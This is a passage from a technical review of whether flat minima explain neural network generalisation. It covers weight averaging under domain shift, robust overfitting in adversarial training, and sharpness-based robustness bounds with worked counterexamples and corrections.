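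On this account, averaging should help when the inputs look different but the correct labels still follow the same rule, because the training data then constrain the predictions less and the variance grows. Averaging does not reduce bias, which grows when the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Consistent with this, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging failed on the version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and digit reverses in the test data.

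They also raise three objections to the flatness explanation. The first concerns a bound that Cha and colleagues had proved:

shifted loss < highest training loss near the weights + ½ × distance between training and test domains + a term for sample size

Flatness affects the first term of the bound, but the distance between domains does not depend on the weights, so the bound adds the same amount for the shift whether the network is flat or sharp. This is a weakness in the theory, but it does not show that flatness is useless.

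The second objection, that averaging beats SAM even though SAM optimises flatness directly, is less persuasive because Cha and colleagues found that averaging produced flatter networks than SAM did. The third is that combining the two methods helps on in-distribution data but fails under shift. In the five-collection comparison, adding SAM to SWAD lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues had not tuned SAM for this combination, but they suggested that SAM makes the averaged weights less diverse, which fits the ensemble account better than the flatness account.

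To make the networks more diverse, Ramé and colleagues averaged weights from separate fine-tuning runs instead of from a single run. The runs started from the same pretrained weights but used different learning rates, weight decay, dropout and augmentation. The averaged network was more accurate on the DomainBed benchmark than earlier averaging methods, and its predictions still closely matched those of an ensemble. An ensemble has no single set of weights, so its accuracy cannot come from being in one flat minimum. The ensemble effect can therefore explain the gains from weight averaging without flatness, although flatness may still contribute.

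### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging small alteration of each training image. It often leads to robust overfitting, in which this adversarial loss keeps falling on training images but starts to rise on test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the adversarial loss changes when the weights change. Networks with flatter adversarial loss surfaces tended to keep more of their robustness on test images. This held across many training methods and hyperparameters, but differences in these could have affected both flatness and robustness.

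A later and larger comparison found no such consistent relationship. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Their outcome was the robust gap, which is accuracy on attacked training images minus accuracy on attacked test images. For three measures computed on attacked training images, the rank correlation τ with this gap was:

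| Measure | τ with the robust gap |
|---|---|
| Estimated sharpness | −0.22 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness | 0.59 |
| Average loss | −0.78 |

Sharper networks had slightly smaller gaps by the first measure but larger gaps by the second, which is based on how large a random weight change the network tolerates. The average loss on attacked training images predicted the gap better than either sharpness measure. A network that barely fits those images has a high loss and little training accuracy to lose, so its gap is small. Both sharpness results may therefore partly reflect how well the networks fitted their training data.

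Comparing networks that differed in only one setting did not give a clear answer either. When only the batch size varied, τ for estimated sharpness averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.55 between groups. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculated τ with one setting fixed while the other seven varied. This can reveal measures that work only for a particular training method, but it removes only one confounder at a time. They concluded that flatness measures tend to correlate poorly with the robust gap, and that sharper networks can have smaller gaps.

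Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, follow curvature during training instead of comparing finished networks. They treat the weights under SGD as a random cloud and derive a PAC-Bayes bound on the adversarial loss. One part of the bound is

curvature-weighted variance = ½ × trace(HΣ)

where H is the Hessian of the adversarial loss and Σ describes the spread of the cloud. In a single direction this is half the curvature times the variance. With a curvature of 100 and a variance of 0.001, it equals 0.05. If a cut in the learning rate reduces the variance to 0.0001, it drops to 0.005. If the curvature then climbs to 1,000, it returns to 0.05.

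This matches the usual course of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images jumps when the learning rate falls and then slowly declines. Xu and Zhang estimated the Hessian and the gradient noise after each epoch and attribute the decline to rising curvature.

The timing does not prove that curvature is responsible, because a lower learning rate raises the limit of 2/η on λmax, and progressive sharpening would then resume even if curvature had no effect on robustness. Over the same epochs, the network fits its attacked training images more closely, which could cause overfitting in other ways. Adversarial weight perturbation, which adds a SAM-like change of weights to adversarial training, is closer to a direct intervention on curvature. Xu and Zhang report that it suppresses the largest curvatures and narrows the robust gap. They also suggest that it can penalise curvature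 too heavily, so the flattest network may not be the best.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues looked for a guarantee in the final layer of a classifier, where sharpness has an exact formula. They used a simplified version of relative flatness that is never smaller than the full measure. For one example it is

relative sharpness = (size of the classifier weights)² × (length of the features)² × sum over classes of p(1 − p)

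where p is the predicted probability of each class. Their bound states that, at a minimum, moving an input by a distance δ raises its loss by at most

½ × (Lδ/r)² × relative sharpness + kmL⁶δ³/(24r³)

L is an upper bound on how fast the features change with the input, r is the length of the shortest feature vector, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The second term does not depend on sharpness, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even for a perfectly flat network. With 10 classes, 512 features, L = r = 1 and a permitted loss increase of 0.1, the guaranteed radius cannot exceed about 0.08.

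Researchers tested the link between flatness and robustness by multiplying the final-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. This changes sharpness without retraining, so the learning rate, batch size and training data cannot explain the results. In the flatter networks, the loss rose much less on most attacked images. But multiplying all the scores by a positive number does not change which is highest, so every prediction stayed the same, as did accuracy on the attacked images (90.33% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10).

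A two-class example shows how the loss can make a model look more robust when its accuracy doesn't change. The first column gives the correct class's score minus the other class's score.

| Difference in scores | Loss, original weights | Loss, weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (original image) | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 (failed attack) | 0.474 | 0.007 |
| −0.5 (successful attack) | 0.974 | 5.007 |

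When the weights are multiplied by 10, a failed attack raises the loss by 0.007 instead of 0.347, and a successful attack raises it by 5 instead of 0.85. Walter and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks, where the loss stayed flat for some distance and then rose suddenly.

They also compared test images within a single network, so differences in training settings again could not confound the comparison. Images with lower relative sharpness had wider regions of nearly constant loss around them. Confidence is a likely cause of both, since an image far from the decision boundary usually gets a confident prediction and can be altered more before that prediction changes.

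Confidence also explains why flatness can be misleading after an attack. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, is 0.0099 when p is 99%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 again at 1%. Walter and colleagues followed images through ten steps of a stronger attack. Relative sharpness rose as the images approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The attacked images ended in large flat regions where the network was confident and wrong. They therefore conclude that flatness gives robustness only close to the points where it is measured.

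### The missing slope

Opazo used three training examples to show that even the local guarantee is flawed. It omits the slope of each example's loss, which can be nonzero at a minimum of the average loss.

In that counterexample, all three examples have the input x = 1, and two of them belong to class 1. The classifier gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of wx, and the average loss is lowest at w = ln 2. For an example of class 1, the loss is then

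loss = ln(1 + 2⁻ˣ)

The slope of the loss at x = 1 is −(ln 2)/3, or about −0.231. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, but the published bound allows an increase of only 0.000011. For a permitted increase of 0.0001, the published formula guarantees a radius of 0.0299. The move of 0.01 is well inside that radius but raises the loss by about 23 times the permitted amount.

Opazo's corrected bound restores the slope. If the features move by a distance d, then

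rise in loss ≤ |g| × d + D²d²/8

where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a permitted increase ε, the guaranteed radius is

radius = 2ε ÷ (|g| + √(|g|² + D²ε/2))

In the counterexample, |g| = 0.231 and D = ln 2. The corrected bound is only slightly above the true increase, and the guaranteed radius falls from 0.0299 to 0.00043. Dividing this radius by L, the limit on how fast the features change, gives a radius for the inputs of a deep network.

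The correction also weakens the argument for flatness, because relative sharpness no longer appears in the guarantee. An example is safer if its loss has a small slope and the classes' weight vectors are close together. Some flat networks have both properties, but low average curvature does not ensure either.

The missing slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone allows. At 0.1%, the slope term was typically about 11 times as large as the curvature term. The corrected bound held in every test, but it became loose for larger moves. At 1%, it was typically 38 times the actual increase in loss.

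### One classifier with many sharpness values

Opazo's second criticism is that the simplified measure, like adaptive sharpness, changes if someone adds the same vector to the weights of every class, even though the predictions stay the same. In the counterexample, the class weights are 0 and 0.693, and their squares add up to 0.48. Adding 10 to both weights raises that sum to 214.3, which makes relative sharpness 446 times as large. The full measure of relative flatness does not have this problem because it uses the differences between class weights.

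Subtracting the average weight vector from every class fixes the simplified measure. In five ordinary ResNets, the correction made little difference because the uncorrected value started only 10% to 12% too high and weight decay reduced the excess during training. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero, however, doubles the value on average.

The problem also affects experiments that use the simplified measure during training, such as those in which Han and colleagues rewarded sharpness. Opazo took pairs of networks that made identical predictions but differed a hundredfold in the simplified measure, and gave each network one training step that rewarded sharpness by that measure. Afterwards, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. They stayed practically identical when the step rewarded the corrected measure instead.

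In longer CIFAR-10 runs, rewarding the uncorrected measure lowered in-distribution accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings as planned. This reproduces the drop and recovery in accuracy that Han and colleagues reported. However, the networks did not consistently memorise their training data before generalising, so the runs leave open whether flatness is necessary for generalisation.
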